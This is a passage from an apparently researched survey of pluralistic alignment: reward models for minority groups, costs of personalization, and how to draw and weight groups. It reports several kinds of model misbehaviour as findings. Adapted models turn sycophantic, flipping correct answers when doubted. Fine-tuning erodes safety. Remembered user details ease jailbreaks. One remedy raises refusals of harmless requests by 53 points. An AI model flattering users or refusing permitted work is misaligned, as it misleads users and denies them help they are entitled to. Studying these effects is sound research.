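| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimization instead of Group Relative Policy Optimization | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

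For the comparison of training methods, the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

Ali and colleagues take the results on disagreement as evidence that minority ratings carry useful information. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data. Each reply had about three raters, so a majority vote leaves about a third as many labels. They also acknowledge in the extended version of the study (2025) that requiring consensus leaves fewer examples. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so only about 260 of the 1,761 could have met that requirement.

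Averaging is a better comparison for majority voting, because both leave one label per reply. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and much more than a majority vote (0.158). Losing the minority's ratings therefore seems to do some harm beyond the loss of data. If one rater in three finds a reply very toxic, that rating changes the average but not the majority vote.

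The ratings came from real people, but the study doesn't show how well any model served them. Black participants found the original replies more emotionally aware than White participants did. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could suit them well and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on 50 replies, but they can't represent the views of every group in the study.

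### Three causes of a gap

A reward model can predict a minority's choices badly because it has too little of the group's data, because the group's preferences oppose the majority's, or because the group's labels are noisier.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag split a group's error into three parts. Variance is error that changes with the training sample, so it is usually larger when data are scarce. Bias is error that remains because the model can't fit the group, as when one score has to suit opposite preferences. Noise is error that even the best possible predictor would make. They prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, a model without extra information can give them equal error only by doing worse than the best possible predictor for at least one of them.

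They also suggest plotting each group's error against the amount of data $n$ and fitting a curve:

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

As data accumulate, the first term shrinks toward zero and the error approaches $c$. If a group's error follows $0.6/\sqrt{n} + 0.2$, it falls from 26% at 100 comparisons to 23% at 400, and never goes below 20%. For pooled training, the developer should increase every group's data by the same factor, because adding only minority comparisons would also raise the minority's share and so change the outcome of any conflict.

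Because both bias and noise contribute to $c$, the curve alone can't separate opposed preferences from noisy labels. Other tests can:

| Test | Too little data | Opposed preferences | Noisier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a pooled model for the group | Near 50% at worst | Can be far below 50% | Near 50% at worst |
| More data from everyone, in the same proportions | Gap narrows | Gap remains | Gap remains |
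| A model trained for this group alone | Still inaccurate | Accurate, given enough data | Still inaccurate |
| Asking the same people again | Same answers | Same answers | Different answers |

Accuracy far below 50% is the clearest sign of opposing preferences, since random guessing would be right half the time. Examples are the 31.5% from ordinary training on DSP and the 42% in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulations.

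Zhao and colleagues' experiments can't show whether some users supply fewer or noisier comparisons, as they suggest, because every simulated user supplied the same number and followed a fixed rule. The minority specialists were also accurate, so the minorities had supplied enough data, at least for a model already trained on everyone's data. That leaves the majority's opposed preferences as the main cause of the gap in those experiments.

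Scarce data matters more when each group has its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares MaxMin-RLHF with a method that learns shared features from all groups' data, much as FedRep does. The uncertainty in the new method's estimates shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of each group's part. The method gave minorities better results than MaxMin-RLHF on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue tasks, especially when the minority's share was low. This suggests that scarce data was part of the problem, since sharing features shouldn't have helped if the only problem was opposed preferences or noise.

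To measure noise, researchers need to ask people the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares how often two different people disagree, $D_{\text{diff}}$, with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, $D_{\text{same}}$. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between people's own average answers to the question. Take the earlier 80–20 split. If a fifth of people always prefer reply B, two random people disagree 32% of the time, but nobody disagrees with themselves, so $\tau$ is 0.64. If everyone prefers A and clicks the wrong reply a fifth of the time, both rates are 32% and $\tau$ is zero.

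Each study of real users provides only half the data needed for this comparison. Ali and colleagues had several people rate the same reply, but each person rated it only once. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments, but each judged replies to their own questions, so their judgments cannot be compared with anyone else's.

Researchers without repeated answers can look at people's reasons instead. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which people labeled posts as hateful, offensive or neither and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Where people disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, pairs who chose different labels overlapped in the words they highlighted about as much as pairs who chose the same label (0.59 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). Careless readers would be unlikely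 to pick out the same words, so the disagreement probably reflects different thresholds for what counts as hateful, though some of the labels could still be mistakes.

Filtering out unusual labels could discard this kind of disagreement along with the errors. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead takes labelers' subpopulations into account to reduce noise while keeping genuine disagreement between groups.

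## What adapting to a group costs

A model can get better at predicting a group's choices while getting worse at other things, such as refusing dangerous requests or solving math problems. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects across eight methods for building reward models, including a single model that ignores the user, a separate model for each user, and a shared model that receives an embedding of the user.

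### When personalization helps

The comparison used three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, amount of information and style. The version of Personal-LLM used here has eight simulated users, each an existing reward model. TL;DR has five real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts.

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement by counting the comparisons on which anyone disagreed, and those on which at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. They also calculated how often each user agreed with the majority vote. The last three columns of the table give average accuracy with the most training data.

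| Dataset | Anyone disagrees | At least 30% disagree | Users' agreement with majority vote | Single model | Separate models | Shared model with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Personalization raised accuracy by up to 37 points on P-SOUPS, where users disagree about nearly everything, but by only four on the Reddit summaries.

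The researchers explain this by the "room for personalization", which is the gap between the accuracy of a model that ignores the user and the consistency of the user's own choices. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the room is 51 points on P-SOUPS and 26 on Personal-LLM. Nobody measured the consistency of the Reddit annotators in TL;DR, but the researchers doubt that people are more than 90% consistent. At 90%, the room on TL;DR would also be 26 points, but no method gained more than four.

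The definition overstates the room for personalization on TL;DR because it includes errors unrelated to disagreement between annotators. A model that predicted the majority vote would match each annotator 81–87% of the time, which leaves only three to nine points for personalization. The single model's accuracy was 64%, mostly because it failed to predict what the annotators agreed on.

Sharing a model also helped only when there was enough data. With 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and the shared model 55%. With 10,000, separate models reached 79% and the shared model 83%. A small group whose preferences oppose everyone else's may therefore do better with a separate model at first, even though small groups usually have the most to gain from sharing.

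Group Preference Optimization (GPO) reached 83% on Personal-LLM for new users after only 30 comparisons, while the single model scored 74%. Training the single model further on up to 300 of the new user's comparisons left it at 71–73%. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a pooled model was a poor starting point for adaptation.

### A minority of one

Dong and colleagues call a user a minority if the majority vote matches fewer than half of that user's choices. They single out User 8 in Personal-LLM, whose choices match the majority vote 33% of the time.

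| Reward model | Accuracy for User 8 | Average for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 35% | 77% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |
| Shared model with embeddings | 57% | 88% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

The single model predicted User 8's choices less accurately than a coin toss. The shared model did better, but was still 14 points less accurate than a model trained only on User 8's data. This negative transfer is not visible in the average over all eight users, because the shared model was more accurate than separate models for six of the other seven. User 7 gained the most from sharing, with 88% accuracy under the shared model and 73% under a separate one.

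GPO was the most accurate method for User 8, but its accuracy fell below 50% for two other users, and it performed poorly for the minority in the PAFO experiments. One simulated user is too few to rank the methods. Variational preference learning had exactly the same accuracy as the single model for all eight users, as posterior collapse would produce.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

To look for side effects, the researchers took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score. They fine-tuned it on each dataset and ran RewardBench again.

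| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, single model | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Personal-LLM, single model | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| TL;DR, single model | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and report a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. In these averages, separate models lost 20 points on ordinary chat, but at most 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning.

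The name is also misleading because the single model, which has no information about users, lost more than the separate models on every measure and dataset. On P-SOUPS it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning. One likely reason is that opposite labels gave it no consistent preference to learn, so training changed its weights without it learning anything useful.

Learning harmless preferences could still make a model less safe. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each unit of detail in a reply and subtracts four for dangerous content. A refusal scores 0, which is higher than the 3 − 4 = −1 for a dangerous answer with three units of detail. The developer then trains the reward model on the preferences of a user who likes detailed replies to ordinary questions, which raises the reward to two points per unit of detail. The dangerous answer now scores 6 − 4 = 2, which is higher than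 the refusal's score.

The user never asked for anything dangerous, and the penalty for danger hasn't changed. A penalty above six would restore the refusal without affecting how the model ranks harmless replies, so the user's taste and safety are compatible. But the user's comparisons include no dangerous replies, so training on them can't raise the penalty.

Training can also damage the model's ability to recognize danger. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) attribute safety losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites an old one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes other researchers' suggestions that safety training is shallow, mostly affecting the first few words of a reply, or that certain features of the new data override it.

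Fine-tuning can make a model forget its safety training even when the data contains no personal preferences. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before, whatever the order of the tasks.

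They then compared two remedies, each mixing 500 safety-related examples into the 5,000 for each task. Training Mistral on model answers to these examples cut its compliance with harmful requests to 51 points below the original level, but its refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 53 points. Training it to match the original model's output scores on the same examples cut harmful compliance by 5 points and raised mistaken refusals by 5. A developer could add the second remedy to any group's training, but it preserves the original model's judgments, including any the group considers wrong.

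### Group alignment and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Training a model on a group's opinions might increase sycophancy, since the model learns what an audience likes to hear. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with three to eight billion parameters and 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status.

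The data came from Pew Research Center surveys. A language model rewrote each survey question as a message to a chatbot and wrote replies arguing for each answer. A reply defending the group's most common answer counted as preferred, and a reply defending any other answer counted as rejected. Groups being compared, such as men and women, had the same questions and the same number of pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

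The researchers adapted each model to each group in three ways: a one-line description in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and direct preference optimization on the pairs. They then measured how often the model favored the group's most common answer on 265 new questions. The table shows the results for direct preference optimization, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Before | After | Gain in points |
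|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

Republicans started with the worst match and gained about half as much as Democrats. Men gained the least of all 13 groups. Differences between education levels and between income levels were too small to distinguish from chance. Zhao and colleagues didn't test why the gains differed. A group may gain less because its answers are further from the starting model's, or because its members agree less with one another. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be specific to those runs.

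The sycophancy tests used prompts that didn't name the user's group. In one test, the model responded to 200 Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged in the wrong. A second language model scored how warmly each response validated the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account, and how much it hedged. In other tests, a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, or challenged the model's answer by asking whether it was sure.

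Adaptation did not generally make the models more sycophantic. After direct preference optimization, models adapted to Democrats scored 2.93 out of 5 for validation, and those adapted to Republicans scored 2.66. The models adapted to Democrats became more validating but less willing to accept the author's account. When challenged, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the models adapted to Republicans. Because the changes went in different directions, a single sycophancy score would hide half or more of them.

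The validation score also doesn't measure agreement. In one post, a father had stopped his 14-year-old daughter from joining an astronomy club. The model adapted to Republicans told him he wasn't at fault and scored 1 for validation. The one adapted to Democrats questioned his decision but called him a concerned and involved parent, and scored 3. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the shifts may therefore reflect moral views the model learned from the group rather than deference to the user.

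The training method made a clear difference. The table averages results over all groups and models, and its last column shows how much accuracy the models lost when a user doubted a correct answer or suggested a wrong one.

| Adaptation | Match with group's common answer | Accuracy lost to misleading users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | not reported |
| Description in the prompt | 40.9% | 4.1 points |
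| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 7.6 points |
| Direct preference optimization | 47.1% | 5.1 points |

Direct preference optimization matched the groups better than supervised fine-tuning did, with less harm to accuracy. Its KL penalty may explain this, although its learning rate was also half that of supervised fine-tuning.

### Preferences, training or the user's profile

Some costs appear even without training. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave 13 models a user profile in the prompt (*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026). Accuracy fell by up to 4.3% on questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. The models also became more sycophantic. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in the profile, 95% of the responses reversed too.

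Telling the models to first consider whether the profile was relevant mostly stopped them from mentioning irrelevant personal details, but it only partly reduced sycophancy. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, the instruction raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 20 to 48 when the model had both a profile and memories of past conversations. Without either, the model scored over 99.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that remembering harmless details about a user made chatbots easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The effect was smallest in a system that stored abstract summaries instead of detailed episodes.

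These results suggest more than one cause. The safety and reasoning losses that Dong and colleagues found seem to come mainly from fine-tuning itself, since training that ignored users did more damage. Sycophancy in response to a visible profile comes from how the model uses the profile. The differences between models adapted to Democrats and Republicans probably come from the opinions themselves, because the questions and training were the same for both.

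A better experiment would separate these causes. Every version would start from the same model and train on the same questions for the same number of steps, with several repeated runs. Some versions would learn the answers of real groups, and others would learn those of randomly assembled groups, a control that Zhao and colleagues suggest. But random groups would mostly share the population's most common answers, which may be closer to the starting model's answers than a real group's are. Researchers would therefore also need artificial groups, made by switching answers on random questions until they differ from the starting model's answers as much as a real group's do.

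Half of the versions would also be trained to match the original model's outputs on safety examples, as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's second remedy. A final set would keep the original weights and receive only a profile.

If the artificial groups' versions lost as much safety as the real groups' versions, the training itself would be the cause. If matching the original outputs prevented the loss and the groups kept their gains, the loss would be avoidable. If the real groups' versions still lost more safety than the artificial groups' versions, something in the real groups' preferences would be the cause.

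Some evidence suggests that side effects are avoidable. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, models trained on women's toxicity ratings differed from those trained on men's in toxicity, but not measurably in emotional awareness. This doesn't rule out small effects or effects on untested abilities.

### The case for shared standards

Even if better training can prevent these losses, someone has to check that it did. Defenders of a common model argue that one version is easier to check than a thousand. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of a serious fault that testing misses. Of 1,000 versions, about ten will have one. If a common model has the same 1% chance, the expected number of people harmed is the same, because its fault would affect everyone. But with a common model, the developer can spend the whole testing budget on one version,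 and a fault that affects everyone is more likely to be noticed and fixed.

A shared model also gives people the same facts to argue from. If neighbors from different groups ask whether a vaccine is safe and each gets an answer that suits their group, they may never learn that they were told different things. And equal training doesn't make every group's version equally good, as the gains for men and women show.

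People can agree on limits even if they disagree about other things, which is the idea behind Gârbacea's bounded personalization. In the invented example, the reward for detail could differ between users as long as the penalty for danger was always large enough. The developer could include the same safety examples in every group's training and refuse to release any version that fails a common test. This answers most of the objection where nearly everyone accepts the limits, though the testing still costs more.

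### When groups disagree about the limits

The reply fails when people disagree about the limits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave, taken from the PRISM dataset. Some people asked for guardrails, and others rejected them. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant unpopular views. A rule that every version must be truthful doesn't determine which of these people the model should satisfy.

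A developer can still insist on well-supported facts, because a group's objection doesn't change whether a claim is true. Holding every group to one standard is harder with offensive language, because much of its harm comes from how people react to it. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) warns that people can use overly permissive personal toxicity settings to produce abuse. Overly strict settings can suppress dialect and reclaimed slurs.

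Some of these disputes disappear if each group can set its own limit. People in PRISM often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, so a strict default that users can relax would satisfy many of them.

Other preferences are about what everyone's models may do. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries whether any aspect of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. Religion and tradition were prominent among these "redlines". If a religious group wants no model to depict a sacred figure, an adapter that stops only its own members from seeing such pictures doesn't meet that request. Another group may want to depict the same figure as art or criticism, and separate versions of the model can't satisfy both.

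A common model doesn't resolve this either, because it also has to allow the picture or refuse it.

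## How groups are drawn and how much each should count

Members of "the religious group" in the dispute over sacred figures often disagree with one another, although the label implies that they agree. A researcher who drew the groups differently could find a different minority, or none at all. Worst-group scores and tests for erasure therefore all depend on how someone chose to draw the groups.

### Six people, two minorities

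Suppose six people choose between a faith-affirming and a secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss."

| Person | Religious? | Age | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Over 60 | Faith-affirming |
| Ben | Yes | Over 60 | Secular |
| Carla | No | Under 30 | Faith-affirming |
| Dan | No | Under 30 | Secular |
| Eva | No | Under 30 | Secular |
| Farid | No | Over 60 | Secular |

If a developer groups users by religion, the minority is Ana and Ben. They prefer opposite replies, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score both replies alike. If the developer groups users by their choices, the minority is Ana and Carla, who both prefer the faith-affirming reply. Carla isn't religious but finds that reply comforting, while Ben is religious but doesn't want to hear about his faith from a chatbot.

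Carla is in the minority in both of her labeled groups. Three of the four nonreligious people and two of the three under-30s prefer the secular reply, so a model adapted to either group would give her the wrong one. Combining the labels doesn't help her, because all three under-30s (Carla, Dan and Eva) are nonreligious, so the combined group is the same three people.

The effect of belonging to one group can depend on which other groups a person belongs to. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) measured how often Americans called a comparison of language models a tie. The interaction between age and ethnicity explained 41% of the variation in tie rates, so the averages for an age group and an ethnic group would be a poor guide to people who belong to both. Age and politics had mostly separate effects, and their interaction explained only 7%.

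Combining traits makes groups more specific but leaves fewer people in each. Five religions, six age bands and five countries make 150 groups, so a survey of 1,500 people would have an average of ten in each. Wu and Bodhwani describe this trade-off and also warn against averaging groups that overlap. In the example, 25% of nonreligious people and 33% of under-30s choose the faith-affirming reply. Weighting the two groups by size gives an average of 29%, which is higher than the true share of 25% among their members because it counts Carla, Dan and Eva twice.

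Grouping people by their judgments avoids the overlap, but it takes many judgments from each person. If each person made only one choice, a single misclick would move Dan into the minority. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) clustered 30 people who had each given 50 judgments. Methods that estimated each person's preferences before clustering depended heavily on the accuracy of those estimates, which are unreliable when data are scarce. Learning the clusters and their reward models together was more stable.

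Clusters may also overlap. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tried dividing preference comparisons into two to six clusters and settled on three. The three clusters had a separation score of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near zero indicate overlap.

Labels let outsiders check a model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) did so and found that reward models consistently favored some demographic groups' opinions over others'. It is easier for a critic to ask whether a model serves Catholics than whether it serves "cluster 2", and Ana and Carla may not know that they belong to the same group.

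### How much of people's disagreement labels explain

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three datasets in which several people judged whether the same text was offensive. No single demographic label explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's judgments of a text. Overall, pairs of people agreed 63–71% of the time, and sharing a label changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

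A group label can explain little of the variation in preferences even when the groups' majorities disagree. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size prefer the faith-affirming reply. The label then explains only 4% of the variation (0.1² ÷ 0.25). Two people from the same group agree 52% of the time, and two from different groups agree 48% of the time. Giving each group the reply its majority prefers would satisfy 60% of people, compared with 50% if everyone got the same reply.

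Labels can also matter a great deal on a few questions even if they explain little on average. If a label explained 40% of the variation on a tenth of the questions and none on the rest, it would explain about 4% on average.

Studies of people's preferences between chatbot replies also find that labels add little. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed the PRISM ratings. A pooled model that ignored who was rating correctly ranked 65.8% of new pairs of replies. Adding people's demographics and their experience with language models lowered this by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the model learned chance differences. A more flexible pooled model raised it by 1.11 points.

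In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had a description of the participant in its prompt. Adding a summary of the person's past preferences to the demographics in that description made little difference. Participants preferred the two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on PRISM, and the one adapted to each individual did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's pooled preferences.

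Labeled groups do differ. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis of what PRISM participants wanted from AI, 23% asked for a friendly or caring system, and men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for one. If men were half of the sample, a gap of that size would explain about 2% of the variation in who asked for one.

Inferred groups don't necessarily explain more. Chen and colleagues found that people differ in lasting ways, above all in how much they like long replies. But when they split each person's conversations (a median of six per person) into random halves and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A developer who clustered people by such estimates would mostly be grouping them by noise.

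Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is better suited to this. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of its prompts, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt, so researchers could use the shared prompts to measure directly how much labels explain. Its annotators also had a median of 26 conversations each, and researchers could use these longer histories to test whether inferred groups are stable.

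Clusters formed from one kind of judgment may also predict another kind poorly. *Conditional Values* (2026) sorted about 41,000 survey respondents into eleven profiles, such as "Religious social traditionalists", but the profiles explained only 0.7% of the variation in how individuals evaluated AI. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), clusters based on people's judgments of sexist tweets had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Those clusters captured something that demographic labels would miss, but they may not predict the same people's views on condolences.

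Methods that train on labeled groups, such as APPA or Group Robust Preference Optimization, can therefore raise a group's average score without helping members like Carla, whose preferences differ from the group's. They should work best where the labels match real differences in preference. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found this pattern in a model with specialized parts for demographic groups. The model did well on datasets with a lot of disagreement and worse where group preferences were weak or absent.

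Labels are also more useful for estimating averages than for predicting individuals. Wang and colleagues prompted language models to predict individual annotators' judgments of whether a text was offensive. Without labels, the models were 58.7% accurate (averaged over offensive and inoffensive cases), and adding labels raised this by at most 0.2 percentage points. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all of a text's annotators, labels cut the squared error from 0.19 to 0.13. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, which makes small differences between groups easier to detect. Labels are therefore reasonable to use for auditing a model or forecasting a survey, but they are a weak basis for choosing how a model should reply to one person.

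### Four ways to weight groups

After drawing the groups, a developer has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose 100 religious people supply 500 comparisons and 400 secular people supply 4,500. The current model gets 60% of the religious group's choices wrong and 20% of the secular group's.

| Weight by | Religious group's share | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
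| Comparisons | 10% | Uses all the data as they come | Rewards whoever labels most |
| People | 20% | Everyone counts the same | A small group always loses a direct conflict |
| Group, equally | 50% | Size doesn't determine influence | Depends on where the lines fall |
| Need (people × error rate) | 43% | Helps those whom the model serves badly | Can reward noisy or extreme choices |

In pooled training, each group counts in proportion to the number of comparisons it supplies, unless a developer changes the weighting. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows from sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lot, so that the raters' influence reflects the makeup of the population. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* gives each cluster its own reward model, so that a cluster doesn't lose influence because it is rare.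 Max–min training and q-fair federated learning give more weight to the groups the model serves worst.

An and Du suggest using the axioms of voting theory to audit learned systems. One axiom, anonymity, requires the result to stay the same when two people swap identities. Giving each person equal weight satisfies this axiom, but giving each group equal weight violates it, because each religious person in the example then counts four times as much as each secular person. Defenders of equal group weights can reply that this difference is intended, as it is when a federal country gives small and large states the same number of senators.

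A harder problem with equal weights is that redrawing the groups can change the outcome. Suppose every religious person prefers the faith-affirming reply and every secular person prefers the secular one. With two equally weighted groups, a pooled reward model gives both replies the same score. Now the developer splits the religious group into Protestants and Catholics and gives all three groups equal weight. The religious side now has twice the secular side's weight, although everyone's preferences and the set of comparisons are unchanged. The gap between the replies' scores rises from zero to $\ln 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a language model that began by giving both replies equally often now gives the faith-affirming one about 1,000 times as often ($2^{10}$).

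When groups are inferred by clustering, the number of clusters has the same effect. Weighting each group by its number of people or comparisons avoids the problem, because splitting a group also splits its weight.

This trick doesn't work on a max–min rule, because two groups with identical preferences have the same score as one. But splitting a group whose members disagree can change the result. Suppose 90% of nonreligious people and 60% of religious people prefer the secular reply. Always giving that reply satisfies 60% of the worse-served group, which is the best any single model can do. If the developer then splits religious people into those who want a faith-affirming reply and those who don't, always giving the secular reply satisfies no one in the first group. Under the max–min rule, the model now gives each reply half the time, which satisfies everyone 50% of the time. Satisfaction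 falls from 90% to 50% among nonreligious people and from 60% to 50% among religious people as a whole.

Dividing people into finer groups also makes it more likely that some group will score low by chance. If a model is 70% accurate for each of ten groups and the developer tests it on 50 comparisons per group, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 60% on average. Fixing the groups before anyone sees the preferences prevents deliberate manipulation, though it doesn't show which grouping is right.

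### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also choose whose feedback to collect before training. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses a language model to predict people's preferences and can replace only some of the predictions with real answers. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others, so the choice of whom to ask determines whose preferences the training data represent accurately.

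They give each person $i$ a utility $U_i$, which is one minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A real answer has no error. The developer then chooses questions to maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\, h_\rho(U_i + \varepsilon), \qquad h_\rho(u) = \frac{u^\rho}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $h_0$ is the logarithm. The weight $w_i$ is a fixed priority, such as double weight for a target group. The number $\rho$, which is at most 1, controls how much extra priority goes to people whose preferences the labels represent badly. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is approximately proportional to

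$$s_{ij}\; w_i\; (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the expected error that the answer would remove.

At $\rho = 1$ the last factor disappears. At $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the settings in the main experiments, removing the same error is worth about 1.6 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.75 as for someone at 0.85. If the second person's weight were doubled, removing the error would be worth more for them than for the first.

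Nobody knows the errors before asking, so the method estimates them from other language models. If the original model gives reply A a 90% chance and the others average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.57. If the others also average 90%, it is 0.09, and the question is probably not worth asking. The method picks the most valuable question, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this maximizes the estimated objective exactly, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right. Because the errors for one person add up, and each further answer raises welfare by less per unit of error removed, choosing the best question at each step produces the best set overall.

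Another theorem covers the case where each group has a minimum standard for its average utility and the budget is large enough to meet all the standards at once. Maximizing the unweighted average can still leave a group far below its standard. But if the groups don't overlap, there are group weights for which at least one of the best allocations at $\rho = 1$ meets every standard.

Suppose a religious and a secular person each have ten comparisons, with expected errors of 0.4 and 0.5 per comparison, and the developer can ask ten questions in total. To maximize average utility, the developer would ask the secular person all ten, giving that person a utility of 1.0 and leaving the religious person at 0.6. If the standards are 0.8 for the religious person and 0.7 for the secular person, asking each five questions would meet both. Giving the religious person 1.25 times the weight makes every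 question equally valuable, so all splits are equally good, including five each and the original one. With any larger weight, all ten questions go to the religious person. In this example, the right weights therefore allow a fair split but don't ensure one, and the developer still has to set the standards.

When $\rho$ is low enough, the group weights stop mattering and the method maximizes the utility of the worst-represented person, provided that only one allocation achieves this maximum. This is the max–min rule applied to individuals.

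The experiments used simulated people with written profiles, and a random tenth of them was the target group. The table gives average utility for the Africa collection, one of the four main collections, when 20% of comparisons had real labels.

| Who supplies real labels | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| People chosen at random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
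| Welfare method, equal weights, $\rho = 1$ | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| Welfare method, target group doubled, $\rho = -5$ | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Finding informative questions helped everyone. Changing the priorities moved four points to the target group with little loss to the rest. Doubling the target group's weight while leaving $\rho$ at 1 had a much stronger effect, sending more than a third of the budget to a tenth of the people.

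These priorities largely disappeared once the researchers trained a language model on the labels. In the two collections where they compared four settings, each average utility for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points between settings. The method still beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. Better questions therefore improved the trained model, but there is little evidence yet that a developer can use this method to direct the improvement to a chosen group.

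### Whose preferences define success

A developer who says that a model "represents people's views" could mean several things. In the opening example, a model that always gives the secular reply matches the preferences of four of the six people (three of the four nonreligious people and one of the two religious people), but not those of Ana or Carla. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim that a model is pluralistic must state whose preferences define success and what the model should do with disagreement. They distinguish between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. A national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey. Of the 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics that they reviewed, only 29 specified both a goal and a group of real people clearly enough to classify.

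Once a developer has named the people and the goal, an experiment can settle whether the model serves them, but not whether the group has a claim to be served on a particular question. A religious group's claim seems strong when its own members ask for comfort and weak when a stranger asks about taxes, but it is disputed when an outsider asks for a picture of a sacred figure.

On a restrictive view, many preferences give a group no claim at all. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found a participant who dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda, and two cases in which people chose the reply with the most mistakes. On this view, a developer owes these people accurate answers, whatever they prefer. Zhang and colleagues don't advocate deploying models trained toward a single set of values, such as traditional ones. They trained such models to find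 out what preference data can teach.

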